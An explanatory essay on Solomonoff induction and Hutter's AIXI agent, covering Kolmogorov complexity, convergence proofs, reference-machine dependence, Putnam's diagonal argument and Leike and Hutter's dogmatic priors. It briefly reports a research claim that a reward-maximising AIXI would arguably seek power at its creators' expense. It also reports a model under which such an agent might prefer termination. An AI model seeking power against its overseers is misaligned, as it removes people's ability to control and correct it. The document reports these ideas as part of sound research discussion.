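# AIXI, Solomonoff induction and the practical progress of AI

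## Background: the question and the ideas it uses

Solomonoff induction and AIXI are mathematical definitions of ideal learning machines. Given a sequence of symbols, Solomonoff induction assigns a probability to each symbol that could come next. AIXI is an agent that also makes predictions and uses them to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. Both are general because they assume only that their subject matter follows some rule a computer could carry out. Neither can be built, because no program can perform the calculations exactly.

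Ray Solomonoff, an American researcher, worked out the predictor around 1960 and published the full account in 1964. Andrey Kolmogorov, a Soviet mathematician, independently developed the measure of complexity on which the theory rests and first published on it in 1963. In 2000, the German computer scientist Marcus Hutter combined Solomonoff's predictor with decision theory and called the result AIXI. Hutter and his doctoral student Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, used the same mathematics to define a numerical measure of machine intelligence.

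A theory of an optimal general agent has existed since 2000, and its predictive half since 1964. Artificial intelligence became far more capable in those decades by other means. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter and Legg, write that this theory is arguably not the main driver of modern AI. The AI achievements they list include faster algorithms for multiplying matrices and the translation of a 500,000-line code base from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, describes the method behind such systems as performance-driven iteration, in which researchers start from something that works, vary it, measure the result and keep what scores better.

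### The theory-first claim

Some sceptics think that this method cannot go much further. They hold the theory-first claim, which is that nobody can build machines much smarter than today's until there is a scientific theory of intelligence. Most of them accept that such machines are possible in principle.

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computation, stated a strong version in an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form. He was sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a program with every mental ability characteristic of people, is possible, and that the field had made no progress towards it in sixty years. He argued that the field lacked philosophy, and that philosophical progress was "a prerequisite for developing" AGIs. He wanted an account of how people create new explanations, and he thought the beginnings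 of one lay in the work of the philosopher Karl Popper, who described the growth of knowledge as conjecture followed by criticism.

In a 2011 magazine article disputing the forecast that superhuman AI would arrive by 2045, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen argued that the necessary software depends on first understanding human cognition. His version is looser than Deutsch's, because it allows other routes. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lists three in his argument: developing a detailed science of the brain, copying brains, and creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought all three were unlikely to succeed by 2045, but he left open, at least in principle, that engineers might get there without the science.

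Some people still make this claim now that there are language models, systems that learn from very large bodies of text. The Effective Altruism Forum post *why i no longer find rationalist ai safety arguments* takes up Deutsch's view and concludes that AGI needs "a breakthrough in philosophy" and will not come from scaling, which means enlarging the networks, their training data and the computation used on them. In *All you need for Intelligence is... What?*, the AI entrepreneur Peter Voss gives the answer as "Theory".

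These writers disagree about what the missing theory should explain, which matters here because the mathematics of Solomonoff and Hutter is an obvious candidate. Deutsch would probably reject it. AIXI is roughly a machine that turns experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas, and he compared that conception of AGI to trying to cure infections by balancing bodily humours. Nguyen's view is milder. He treats formal accounts of intelligence as idealisations that researchers can study, but does not think they are foundations for the field in the way that mass or charge is for physics.

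### Agents, environments and rewards

An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. The environment it interacts with is a rule that turns its actions into observations and rewards. Each reward is a number, and the agent's task is to get the largest total over time.

Suppose a program orders bread for a shop. Its action each evening is the number of loaves it orders. The next day it receives an observation, such as the number of loaves sold and the weather, and a reward, which here is the day's profit. The environment includes the customers, the weather and a rival shop. The program's history is all its orders, observations and rewards so far, and its policy is the rule that picks each order from that history. Even a poor rule, such as "order yesterday's sales plus ten", is a policy.

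If the bread shop's loaves run out by noon, the program can't tell from the sales figure how many more people wanted one. It can find out only by ordering more than seems sensible and paying for the waste. An empty shelf on Monday may also drive away a customer who would have come on Friday, so the program can't judge an order by one day's profit. It also starts without knowing what the customers are like. Genewein and colleagues list the general forms of these difficulties as the basic problems that any agent in an unknown environment must solve: when to explore, which past action deserves the credit for a reward, and how to act while uncertain.

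They also count the reward rule as part of the environment. The same shop with a reward for wasting as little bread as possible would be a different environment, with a different best policy, so the same vocabulary can cover a very wide range of tasks. Pure prediction is simpler because the predictor's guesses don't affect what comes next.

### How developers make a modern system

Today's leading systems are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions to trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers make one in two main stages. In pretraining, they run the network over an enormous body of text, and at each point it outputs a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The training penalty is log loss, which grows as the probability of the token that actually occurs shrinks. Measured in bits, the penalty is one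 for a token given probability one half, ten for a token given probability 1 in 1,024, and almost zero for a near-certainty. After each batch of text, an optimisation procedure shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty. According to Genewein and colleagues, the text collections have reached three trillion tokens. The pretrained network is good at continuing text but unreliable at doing what a user asks, so developers tune it further, first on examples of instructions and good responses, and then by reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. In the common version, the network writes answers, people judge which they prefer, and training uses those judgments as the reward to make the preferred kind of answer more probable. The network is now a policy in the sense above, where the history is the conversation so far and the action is the next token.

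### Programs and their length

The formal theories start with the idea of a program. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described a model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. One table might add numbers and another might sort them. Turing showed that a single table can do what any other table does if the tape begins with a coded description of the machine to imitate. A machine with such a table is called a universal Turing machine, and the coded description is, in modern terms, a program. A laptop is also a universal machine, apart from the limit on its memory.

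A program is a string of bits, so its length can be used to measure how simple something is. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen universal machine, called the reference machine.

Two sequences of a million binary digits can have very different values of K. If a sequence alternates, 010101 and so on, a very short program can print it, in effect "print 01 five hundred thousand times", and K is perhaps a few hundred bits. Making the sequence a thousand times longer would add only about ten bits to K, because only the number of repetitions changes. If the sequence instead records a million flips of a fair coin, it has no pattern to exploit, so the program has to contain the digits themselves and K is about a million bits.

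A million coin flips could produce the alternating sequence, or another sequence with a short program, but this is very unlikely. There are fewer short programs than long sequences, and each program prints at most one sequence. Of all the binary sequences of a million digits, fewer than one in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter than the sequence itself. A sequence that looks random can still have a small K, however. For example, the first million binary digits of pi look like coin flips, but a short program calculates them.

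The exact value of K depends on the reference machine. Any universal machine can run the programs of any other with an interpreter, a translating program of fixed length, so changing the machine changes K by at most the length of an interpreter. This difference hardly matters for a sequence of a million digits, but it can outweigh everything else that affects K for a sequence of twenty.

The theories also describe environments by programs, so they cover only computable ones. Genewein and colleagues defend this limit with the widely held conjecture that a Turing machine can simulate any process that is physically possible with finite resources. They note that the physicist Roger Penrose has proposed an exception for consciousness. Deutsch agrees with them on this point, and his confidence that AGI is possible rests on the same universality of computation.

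### Incomputable and intractable

A quantity is incomputable when no program can produce the exact answer in every case, however long it runs. K is incomputable. Running every candidate program and looking at its output won't always identify the shortest one for a sequence, because some candidates never stop, and Turing proved that no general procedure can tell which ones. Even after finding a short program for the sequence, a searcher may not know whether a shorter one that is still running will eventually print it too.

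No program can calculate K for every sequence, however clever its method. Suppose a program of ten thousand bits could. A few added lines could make it go through all sequences in order and print the first one whose K is above a million. The extended program would be perhaps eleven thousand bits long, but by the definition of K, no program of a million bits or fewer can print that sequence, so the original program cannot exist.

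An intractable problem is one that a program could solve, but only with an impractical amount of time or memory. Playing chess perfectly is an example. A program that follows every line of play to its end and works backwards would eventually finish, because the rules make every game finite. But there are more than 10^40 legal positions, and a computer that checked a billion billion of them each second would need hundreds of trillions of years. Faster hardware helps at least a little with an intractable problem, but it cannot make K computable.

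Approximation is possible in both cases. Chess programs beat every human player without having solved chess, and Genewein and colleagues point out that limits of this sort often concern the worst case, while approximate methods do well in practice with a small fraction of the computation. For K, the length of any program that prints the sequence is an upper bound. A longer search can lower that bound, but the searcher never learns how far it still is from K.

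### Bayes' rule over a list of hypotheses

The last idea is Bayes' rule, the standard way to learn from evidence by revising probabilities. Given a list of hypotheses, we multiply the current probability of each one by the probability that the new observation would have if that hypothesis were true. We then scale the results so that they add up to one.

Suppose that binary digits arrive one at a time and that three hypotheses about their source start out equally probable. The digits are 1, 0, 1.

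| Hypothesis | At the start | After 1 | After 1, 0 | After 1, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every digit is 1 | 1/3 | 2/5 | 0 | 0 |
| The digits alternate, beginning with 1 | 1/3 | 2/5 | 4/5 | 8/9 |
| A fair coin decides each digit | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/9 |

The first digit is certain under both definite rules but only half likely under the coin, so it raises the probability of the rules relative to the coin. The 0 then rules out "every digit is 1". To predict the fourth digit, a mixture predictor averages the predictions of all the hypotheses, weighted by their current probabilities. A 0 is certain under alternation and half likely under the coin, so the weighted average is 17/18, or about 94 per cent.

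The answer depends on the starting probabilities, which statisticians call the prior. If the coin had started at 98 per cent and each definite rule at 1 per cent, alternation would have reached only about 8 per cent after the same three digits. More evidence can overcome a poor prior, and after ten alternating digits the figure would be 91 per cent. But evidence cannot help a hypothesis that is not on the list, because it has no probability to raise. Anyone designing a general learner therefore has to decide which hypotheses to list, and how much weight to give each, before any data arrive. Solomonoff listed every program and gave the shorter ones more weight.

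## Solomonoff induction: the ideal predictor

Solomonoff's rule for the starting weights is that each extra bit halves them, so a program of ℓ bits begins with weight 2^−ℓ. Coin tosses give the same numbers. If we write a program by tossing a coin for every bit, we have a 1 in 8 chance of producing any particular 3-bit program, and a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing any particular 10-bit program. The Solomonoff prior of a sequence x, written M(x), is the probability that the reference machine prints something beginning with x when we feed it an endless stream of coin tosses. As a formula:

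M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p), summed over every program p whose output begins with x

The machine in this definition reads its input in one direction and never erases its output. The sum counts each program only up to the bit that completes x, so a program with useless bits added at the end isn't counted again.

Solomonoff induction predicts that the symbol a will follow the data x with probability M(xa)/M(x), where M is the prior. The denominator is the total weight of the programs that fit the data so far, and the numerator is the weight of those that also print the symbol a next. This is Bayes' rule applied to all programs.

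### A worked example

Suppose the data are 0101010101 and that there are only three programs, with lengths invented for the example.

| Program | Length | Starting weight | Share before the data | Share after ten digits | Next digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: prints only zeros | 3 bits | 1/8 | 79.5% | 0 | – |
| B: alternates 01 for ever | 5 bits | 1/32 | 19.9% | 32/33, or 97% | 0 |
| C: alternates for ten digits, then prints ones | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0.6% | 1/33, or 3% | 1 |

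A starts with most of the weight, but the second digit rules it out. B and C both fit all ten digits, so their weights differ only because B is five bits shorter. That gives B 2^5, or 32, times the weight of C, so the predictor assigns a probability of 97 per cent to the eleventh digit being 0. If it is 1 instead, B is ruled out and C holds all the weight from then on.

The real sum has infinitely many terms. It includes programs that alternate for a thousand digits before changing, programs that contain the ten digits and copy them out, and programs that use later coin tosses as random input. A program of the last kind could print a 1 whenever the next two tosses are both heads, and so imitate a source that produces a 1 a quarter of the time. The prior therefore covers both fixed sequences and random sources, as long as a program can calculate their probabilities.

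Some programs print the digits x and then run forever without printing another. Their weight counts towards M(x) but not towards M(x0) or M(x1), so the probabilities of the two possible next digits can add up to less than one. Solomonoff fixed this by rescaling the probabilities. Leaving out the programs that get stuck would not work, because no program can list exactly those that keep printing.

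### The convergence theorem

In 1978 Solomonoff showed that M's predictions converge on the true probabilities of any computable source, even though M isn't told what the source is. Suppose a computable source μ produces the data, and let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program that turns coin tosses into sequences with μ's probabilities. The error at each step is the squared difference between the probabilities that M and μ give to a symbol, summed over all possible symbols and averaged over the sequences that μ might have produced so far. Over infinitely many steps, these errors add up to at most K(μ) × ln 2, or about 0.69 K(μ). Because this total is finite, the errors must shrink towards zero.

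The coin tosses fed to the machine begin with the shortest program for μ with probability 2^−K(μ), and the machine then prints x with probability μ(x). Other programs can only add to the probability of x, so M(x) is at least 2^−K(μ) × μ(x) for every sequence x. This property is called dominance.

Under log loss, dominance gives a bound on errors. Probabilities of successive symbols multiply, so a predictor's total log loss on a sequence is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the whole sequence. By dominance, M's total loss can exceed that of the true source μ by at most K(μ) bits, however long the sequence is. The average excess is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and it is a sum with one term for each step.

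The last step uses the standard result that squared error is at most ln 2 times the KL divergence in bits (quoted in Li and Teng, 2026, *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*). For example, if a coin is fair and the predictor gives heads a probability of three quarters, the squared error is 0.125 and the KL divergence is about 0.21 bits, so the bound is 0.144. Summing the inequality over all steps gives the theorem.

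For a source with a 1,000-bit program, the bound on the total error is 693. If the data are binary, a forecast that is off by ten percentage points adds 0.02 to the total, so on average fewer than 34,700 forecasts can ever be off by that much or more.

If the 1,000-bit program prints a fixed sequence, we can count mistakes instead. Suppose the predictor always guesses the digit with more weight behind it. Each wrong guess then eliminates programs holding at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than one and never falls below the true program's 2^−1000, so the predictor can make at most 1,000 wrong guesses. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) states that prediction is perfect after fewer than N errors on an N-bit source. However, the theorem doesn't limit how late the last error can come. A short program can alternate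 between 0 and 1 for a million digits and then print only ones, and the predictor will probably guess wrong at the switch.

The guarantee is also weak at the start. A thousand bits is only about 125 characters of text, yet the theorem allows the predictor to get all of the first thousand digits wrong. For a source that needs a one-megabyte program, the bound is about 5.5 million.

The theorem assumes that the source is computable. In *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), a critical survey of the theory, the philosopher Sterkenburg calls this a real restriction that is hard to evaluate, since nobody knows whether nature produces only computable data. But part of the result holds without the assumption. M also dominates every computable predictor, so if a rival forecasting program is 1,000 bits long, M's total log loss on any sequence is at most 1,000 bits worse than the rival's. M may do badly on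 a sequence that follows no computable rule, but then no computable predictor does much better.

### Why no program can compute it

To calculate M(x) exactly, we would need to know which programs print x, but no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever print the rest of x. This obstacle, known as the halting problem, also makes K incomputable.

We can still approach M(x) from below. We run the first program for one step, then the first two programs for two steps each, then the first three for three, and so on, so that every program eventually gets as much time as it needs. When a program first prints x, we add its weight to a running total. The total never falls and tends to M(x), but we never know how far below M(x) it still is. Grau-Moya and colleagues define a version with limits on program length, running time and output length. Any such version is computable,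 and it rises to M as the limits grow. The computation required also grows quickly, since there are about 10^30 programs of 100 bits. The speed prior, which also penalises slow programs, is one attempt to reduce that computation.

Predictions are harder to approximate than the prior, because a prediction is a ratio of two rising totals, so its estimate can move in either direction. In the worked example, suppose that the search finds C before B. The only program found so far that fits the data then prints a 1 next, so the estimated probability of a 1 is 100 per cent. When the search finds B, the estimate falls to 3 per cent. More computation will eventually bring the estimate to the right value, but Sterkenburg points out that no particular extra step is guaranteed to bring it closer.

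### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a formal logic of induction. Putnam required such a logic to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern. He proved that no method can meet both requirements.

For any predictor, the proof builds a binary sequence that the predictor fails to learn. Each digit is the one to which the predictor gives the lower probability, based on the digits so far, or 0 if the two probabilities are equal. If the predictor is computable, so is the sequence, because a program can run the predictor and choose each digit by this rule. However many digits the predictor has seen, it never gives the correct next digit a probability above one half.

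Laplace's rule of succession, for example, estimates the probability that the next digit is 1 as (number of ones so far + 1)/(number of digits so far + 2). We can build a sequence that defeats this rule by always choosing the digit it considers less likely, or 0 if there is a tie. The first estimate is one half, so the first digit is 0. The estimate then falls to one third, so the second digit is 1, which brings the estimate back to one half. Continuing this way gives 010101…, the alternating sequence from the earlier example. We could repair the rule by adding alternation to its list of hypotheses, but the repaired predictor would have its own defeating sequence.

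By the convergence theorem, M learns every computable sequence, so Putnam's argument gives a second proof that M is incomputable. This proof is more awkward for the theory because the argument also shows that any predictor we might build in M's place will fail to learn some computable sequence.

Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov who made Solomonoff's theory rigorous around 1970, widened the class of hypotheses from computable probability rules to those that a program can approach from below. M belongs to this wider class and dominates everything in it, so Putnam's original diagonal construction fails. But Sterkenburg shows that a version of the construction succeeds against M's predictions, which are ratios and so can't be approached from below. He also rejects the defence that Solomonoff's definition is the best available compromise between Putnam's two demands, arguing that if both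 are real requirements, then "there can be no universal prediction method".

That criticism of the word "universal" seems right. It matters less for prediction in practice, because a sequence that defeats a predictor has to be constructed for that particular predictor, and ordinary data have no reason to look like that.

### The choice of reference machine

M depends on the machine that runs the programs. The invariance theorem limits the difference in K between two machines to the length of an interpreter, and it also limits the difference between their priors. If each machine can run the other's programs using an interpreter of at most c bits, each prior gives every sequence at least 2^−c times the probability that the other gives it.

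The interpreter can be long, however. A 1,000-bit interpreter can shift the weights of two hypotheses by a factor of 2^1000 and could double the error bound for the 1,000-bit source from 693 to 1,386. Young (2026) notes in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that a poor enough choice of machine makes the bound as large as we like. The choice matters even more for agents, because their early actions can have lasting consequences.

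When there is little data, the choice of universal machine can reverse the forecast. Suppose we design a machine on which C takes 5 bits and B takes 10. The definition of a universal machine allows this, since the lengths depend only on which operations the machine has built in. After 0101010101, C holds 32/33 of the weight, and the predictor gives a 97 per cent probability that the next bit is 1, the opposite of the earlier machine's forecast from the same data.

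Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, calls machines of this kind "gruesome", after a riddle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Goodman defined an emerald as "grue" if someone has already observed it and it is green, or if nobody has yet observed it and it is blue. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" looks simpler than "all emeralds are grue", but only in a language that has a word for green and not one for grue. Measuring simplicity by program length does not settle the riddle, because the same problem arises in the choice of machine.

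The usual reply is that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences. An eleventh digit of 0 rules out C on any machine. More generally, any two Solomonoff priors dominate each other, so by a standard theorem of Bayesian statistics their predictions almost surely converge as data accumulate. Two versions of M can disagree forever on some sequences, but the set of such sequences has probability zero under both priors.

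Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, also suggest putting what we already know before the data. If we place a large library before the ten digits, a program that predicts the library well probably already contains an ordinary way of describing things. Adding "alternate for ever" should then take little extra code, even on a gruesome machine.

Both replies depend on fixing the machine before looking at the data. Sterkenburg points out that if we fix the data first, however long, and then choose two machines, their verdicts can differ by any amount. An opponent could design a machine that is gruesome about the library too. Someone who chooses a common programming language in advance is unlikely to end up with such a machine, but this reason for preferring one language comes from outside the theory, under which all universal machines are equally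 good. Neth reports that Rathmanner and Hutter looked into whether some machines are more natural than others and reached no firm conclusion.

### Approximating the ideal

Solomonoff accepted that nobody could run his predictor and described it as a "gold standard" for practical systems to approximate. Neth accepts, for the sake of argument, that such an ideal may be valuable and that long-run convergence answers the worry about the choice of universal machine. He objects that the two defences don't work together.

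Any predictor we can use must be computable, and by Putnam's argument every computable predictor gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two computable approximations to Solomonoff's prior will generally give probability zero to different sequences, so neither need dominate the other, and the convergence theorem for Bayesian priors no longer applies. Neth cites a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that at least one of two such predictors must give positive probability to their moving towards maximal disagreement as they see the same data. We could use only approximations that give probability zero to the same sequences, but that would rule out some computable patterns in advance, which Solomonoff's prior was meant to avoid.

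A defender might answer that M represents our real beliefs and that the approximations are just tools for calculating them. Neth doubts that a physical agent can hold beliefs it cannot represent or act on. His reply seems strong, but his argument shows only that the approximations aren't guaranteed to agree. He gives no example of two approximations that anyone would want to build and that keep disagreeing for long.

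Li and Teng bound the error of approximations to the ideal mixture. If a predictor's expected log loss on data drawn from the mixture exceeds the mixture's own by at most η bits, its total squared error on a particular source μ can be as large as K(μ) + η × 2^K(μ), up to a constant factor. This worst case occurs for infinitely many sources.

Some sources begin with a sequence that is very improbable under the mixture. An approximate predictor can guess at random after that opening and hardly add to its average loss, because the opening almost never comes up. But when the data come from that source, the opening is certain. With η at a millionth of a bit, the extra error could be around 1 for a 20-bit source and around 10^295 for a 1,000-bit one. Averaged over sources, weighted by the prior, the extra error is only of the order of η. A good approximation therefore predicts well for typical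 draws from the prior but can be useless for a particular complicated source.

Sterkenburg argues that the advice to approximate M is nearly empty. For any computable predictor, we can find a universal machine and a set of limits that make it count as an approximation of M. Every existing method therefore already follows the advice, so it gives a designer no reason to prefer one method over another.

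### Whether simplicity is a reason for belief

Defenders of Solomonoff induction present it as a precise way to combine Occam's razor, the maxim that we should prefer the simplest explanation, with Epicurus's principle that we should keep every explanation that fits the data. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that this combination resolves several long-standing puzzles about evidence.

Solomonoff induction can confirm general laws, which Laplace's rule cannot do. Laplace's rule treats the source as a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at first. After a million ones, it gives a probability of about 0.999999 that the next digit is a 1, but only about one half that the next million digits are all ones. It gives exactly zero to the law "every digit is a 1", because a prior spread evenly over a continuous range gives no probability to any single bias, and no evidence can raise a probability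 of zero. Under Solomonoff's prior M, the law has a short program and so a positive weight from the start, and its probability rises towards one as more ones appear. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, counts this ability to confirm universal laws among the main advantages of Solomonoff's prior.

This advantage over Laplace's rule comes from giving the law some positive weight, which a prior can do without favouring short programs. The convergence theorem doesn't depend on favouring short programs either. Its proof uses the fact that M includes every source with a positive weight, and any other positive weights would also give convergence, with a bound of ln(1/weight of μ) in place of K(μ) × ln 2. Sterkenburg concludes that dominance makes the predictor reliable and that it isn't clear what Occam's razor adds.

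There is still some reason to favor short programs. A prior's weights over an infinite list of hypotheses must sum to one, so only finitely many hypotheses can have more than any given positive weight. There are also 2^1000 strings of 1,000 bits, so if each were a separate program, their average weight could be at most 2^−1000. Any prior must therefore favor hypotheses that come early in some ordering.

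This argument doesn't determine the ordering, though. We can turn any prior into a measure of length by giving each hypothesis a description of about log2(1/weight) bits, so every prior favours what is simple in some language. On the gruesome machine, C is the simple hypothesis. If we say the world is simple in a way that helps prediction, we must mean simple in a particular language, and whether that is true depends on the world. Sterkenburg would have researchers ask what each real learning method assumes and for what kind of data that assumption is a good one.

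## AIXI: the ideal agent and what its optimality means

AIXI weights programs the same way Solomonoff induction does, but its actions affect what it sees next. Because of this difference alone, several of Solomonoff induction's guarantees do not hold for AIXI.

### Hutter's formula

AIXI and its environment take turns. At step t the agent takes an action aₜ, and the environment returns a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ. The agent's lifetime is m steps. At step t, AIXI takes the action given by:

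argmax(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) max(aₜ₊₁) Σ(eₜ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) (rₜ + … + rₘ) × W

W = Σ 2^−ℓ(p), summed over every program p that prints e₁…eₘ when it reads a₁…aₘ

Each program p is a candidate environment. It reads the agent's actions one at a time and prints a percept after each, so a percept can depend on earlier actions but not on later ones.

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. A complete life is the history so far followed by one possible sequence of actions and percepts up to step m. For each life, W is the total weight of the programs that would produce it. Programs that don't reproduce the history contribute nothing, as under Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule would also divide by the total weight of the programs that fit the history, but that total is the same for every action, so leaving it out doesn't change which action is best. The formula then multiplies W by the sum of the rewards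 still to come in that life.

The rest of the formula works backwards from the last step. For each possible last action, Σ(eₘ) adds up the results over every percept that could follow it, and max(aₘ) keeps the largest sum. AIXI then applies the same two operations to step m − 1, and so on back to the present, where argmax returns the best action instead of its value. Because each max is inside the sums over earlier percepts, AIXI plans to choose each later action based on what it will have seen by then.

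Hutter reaches the formula in two stages in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007). He first supposes that the agent knows the true probabilities of its environment, which he calls μ. The agent can then find the best action by searching the tree of possible futures, as programs do for games with dice. If μ is computable and the numbers of actions, percepts and steps are finite, a computer can complete this search, given enough time. He then replaces μ with the mixture of all programs, ξ, because the mixture's predictions converge on those of μ. The name AIXI joins "AI" to the Greek letter xi.

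The agent has to add up all future rewards, not only the next one. Hutter's example is an agent that plays one chess game after another and receives a reward only when it wins. If it looked only one step ahead, it would see no reward in almost any position and have no reason to prefer one move to another. Hutter leaves open how far ahead the agent should look when there is no natural end point. The usual answer is to discount later rewards, giving them less weight so that their sum stays finite.

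Most reinforcement learning methods describe the world by a state that can recur, and learn what to do in each state. AIXI uses its whole history instead. Hutter considers an agent that receives something like video images, runs for about four billion steps and could encounter any of about 2^65,536 combinations of action and percept, so it would almost never see exactly the same thing twice. Using the whole history requires an enormous search. Even with two actions and two percepts, each step multiplies the number of possible histories by four, so a hundred steps give about 10^60 of them. W is also incomputable.

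In the step-by-step form of AIXI's expected reward, a program that gets stuck and prints no more percepts counts as a world that gives no further reward, and some researchers interpret this as a chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example in which one action safely gives a reward of 1, while another gives 2 but each time has an even chance of ending everything before the reward arrives. If successive rewards are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3. Under this interpretation, an agent whose rewards were all negative would prefer death. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for the interpretation, and in an alternative version they treat the probability lost to such programs as ignorance.

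The same paper extends AIXI from rewards to a much wider class of goals. One reason is that maximizing reward would arguably lead AIXI to seek power even at the expense of its creators, whatever rewards they chose to give it.

### Two arms

Suppose a machine has two levers, or arms. Arm a always gives a reward of 0.5. Arm b always gives a reward of 1 in a good world, which has weight 1/4, and 0 in a bad world, which has weight 3/4. One pull of b is enough to tell the worlds apart.

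With four steps left, always pulling a earns 2. If the agent pulls b first, it receives either 1 or 0. After a 1, only the good world fits the history, so the best plan is to keep pulling b, for a total of 4. After a 0, the best plan is to go back to a, for a total of 0 + 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. Weighted by the probabilities of the two worlds, trying b is worth 1/4 × 4 + 3/4 × 1.5 = 2.125, so AIXI tries b. If it pulled a first instead, it would earn 0.5 and have three steps left, which are worth 1.5 whether or not it then tries b, for a total of 2.

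| Steps left | Always a | Try b first, good world has weight 1/4 | Try b first, good world has weight 1/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.125 | 1.75 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 5.25 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 5.875 | 5.05 |

As Genewein and colleagues point out, AIXI explores only where it expects the knowledge to be useful, and it stops once it is sure enough. Many learning systems add a bonus for novelty, but Hutter's formula contains no instruction to explore. Exploration has value for AIXI only through the better choices it makes possible later.

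In the table, trying b is worthwhile when the number of steps left is greater than the odds against the good world. The odds are 3 to 1 when the good world has weight 1/4, and 9 to 1 when it has weight 1/10. In AIXI, program lengths determine these odds. If the good world's program is one bit longer than the bad world's, the odds are 2 to 1, and each further bit doubles them. If it is 20 bits longer, the agent needs more than a million steps left for b to be worth trying. With fewer steps, it always pulls a, so it never learns whether that was the right choice.

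### What Hutter proved

AIXI has the highest expected reward of any agent when rewards are averaged over all computable environments, weighted by AIXI's own prior. This follows almost directly from the definition, since AIXI chooses the action with the highest average reward under those weights. Genewein and colleagues note that AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment. In the bad world above, an agent that never touched b would get more reward.

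As AIXI acts, its estimate of its future reward converges to the true value, for much the same reason that Solomonoff's predictions converge. But this holds only for the policy AIXI follows. An agent that always pulls arm a learns that it yields 0.5 and comes to predict its own reward perfectly, while its estimate of arm b can stay wrong forever.

Hutter also proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This property doesn't depend on how the environments are weighted, but it gives no reason to prefer AIXI to other policies, because Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

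Given any policy and a rival that beats it in some environment, the proof constructs another environment where the rival does worse. Suppose the given policy is "always do nothing". Since the rival beats it somewhere, the two must act differently after some history. The new environment produces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent's next action is to do nothing, and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse here, so it is not at least as good as the given policy in every environment. The new environment stores only one finite history and one action, so it is computable even when the given policy is not.

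### Reference machines that ruin the agent

Without Pareto optimality, AIXI's claim to be optimal rests on its prior, which depends on the choice of reference machine. For a predictor, that choice adds only a limited number of errors, but Leike and Hutter show that a bad choice can leave an agent with almost none of the reward it could have earned.

In one of their examples, the machine reads the first m bits of each program as a mask, where m is the agent's lifetime. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. Wherever the mask has a 1, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one before passing it to the rest of the program. All masks are equally probable, so after averaging over them, every sequence of actions leads to the same distribution of percepts. AIXI then expects the same reward whatever it does, so every policy is optimal.

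Someone would have to choose this machine deliberately. Leike and Hutter call it unnatural because its shortest program is longer than m bits and the trick fails if the agent lives longer than the designer planned.

Their other example, the dogmatic prior, is harder to dismiss. We choose any computable policy π, for instance "always pull arm a". We then define an environment ν that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π. The first time the agent does anything else, ν gives it a reward of 0 and goes on doing so for ever. The new prior is

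½ × ν + ε/2 × ξ

where ε is a small number. It still gives some weight to every computable environment, so it qualifies as a universal prior in the same sense as the original.

Let ε be 0.01. While the agent pulls a, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so nothing it sees can change their relative weights, which stay at about 99 per cent for ν and 1 per cent for ξ. If it keeps pulling a, it expects a reward of about 0.5 per step. If it pulls b, its reward under ν is zero from then on, and even if the reward under ξ were 1 at every step, the average would be less than 0.01 per step. AIXI therefore never pulls b. In the earlier example, a long enough life made the trial worthwhile, but here no life is long enough, because the expected loss from pulling b grows with the number of steps.

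The agent leaves π only if the rewards it expects from π fall to about ε. With other policies, Leike and Hutter make AIXI go round a loop forever or fail at a simple game in which it earns 1 for each binary digit it guesses correctly. If π guesses only every third digit correctly, a dogmatic AIXI scores one third, which is worse than tossing a coin. An agent that cared only about its next reward would be safe, because later punishments would not affect its choices.

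A machine can have this prior and still need only a short interpreter to run the original machine's programs. By Leike and Hutter's bound, about seven bits are enough when ε is 0.01. If we used the dogmatic machine to predict a fixed sequence, those seven bits would allow at most seven extra mistakes. A predictor sees data that contradict its false beliefs, but an agent's false belief about an action can keep it from ever taking that action and seeing such data. This is why Leike and Hutter conclude that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI. The universal intelligence measure also depends on the choice of machine, since AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum on a measure defined with another.

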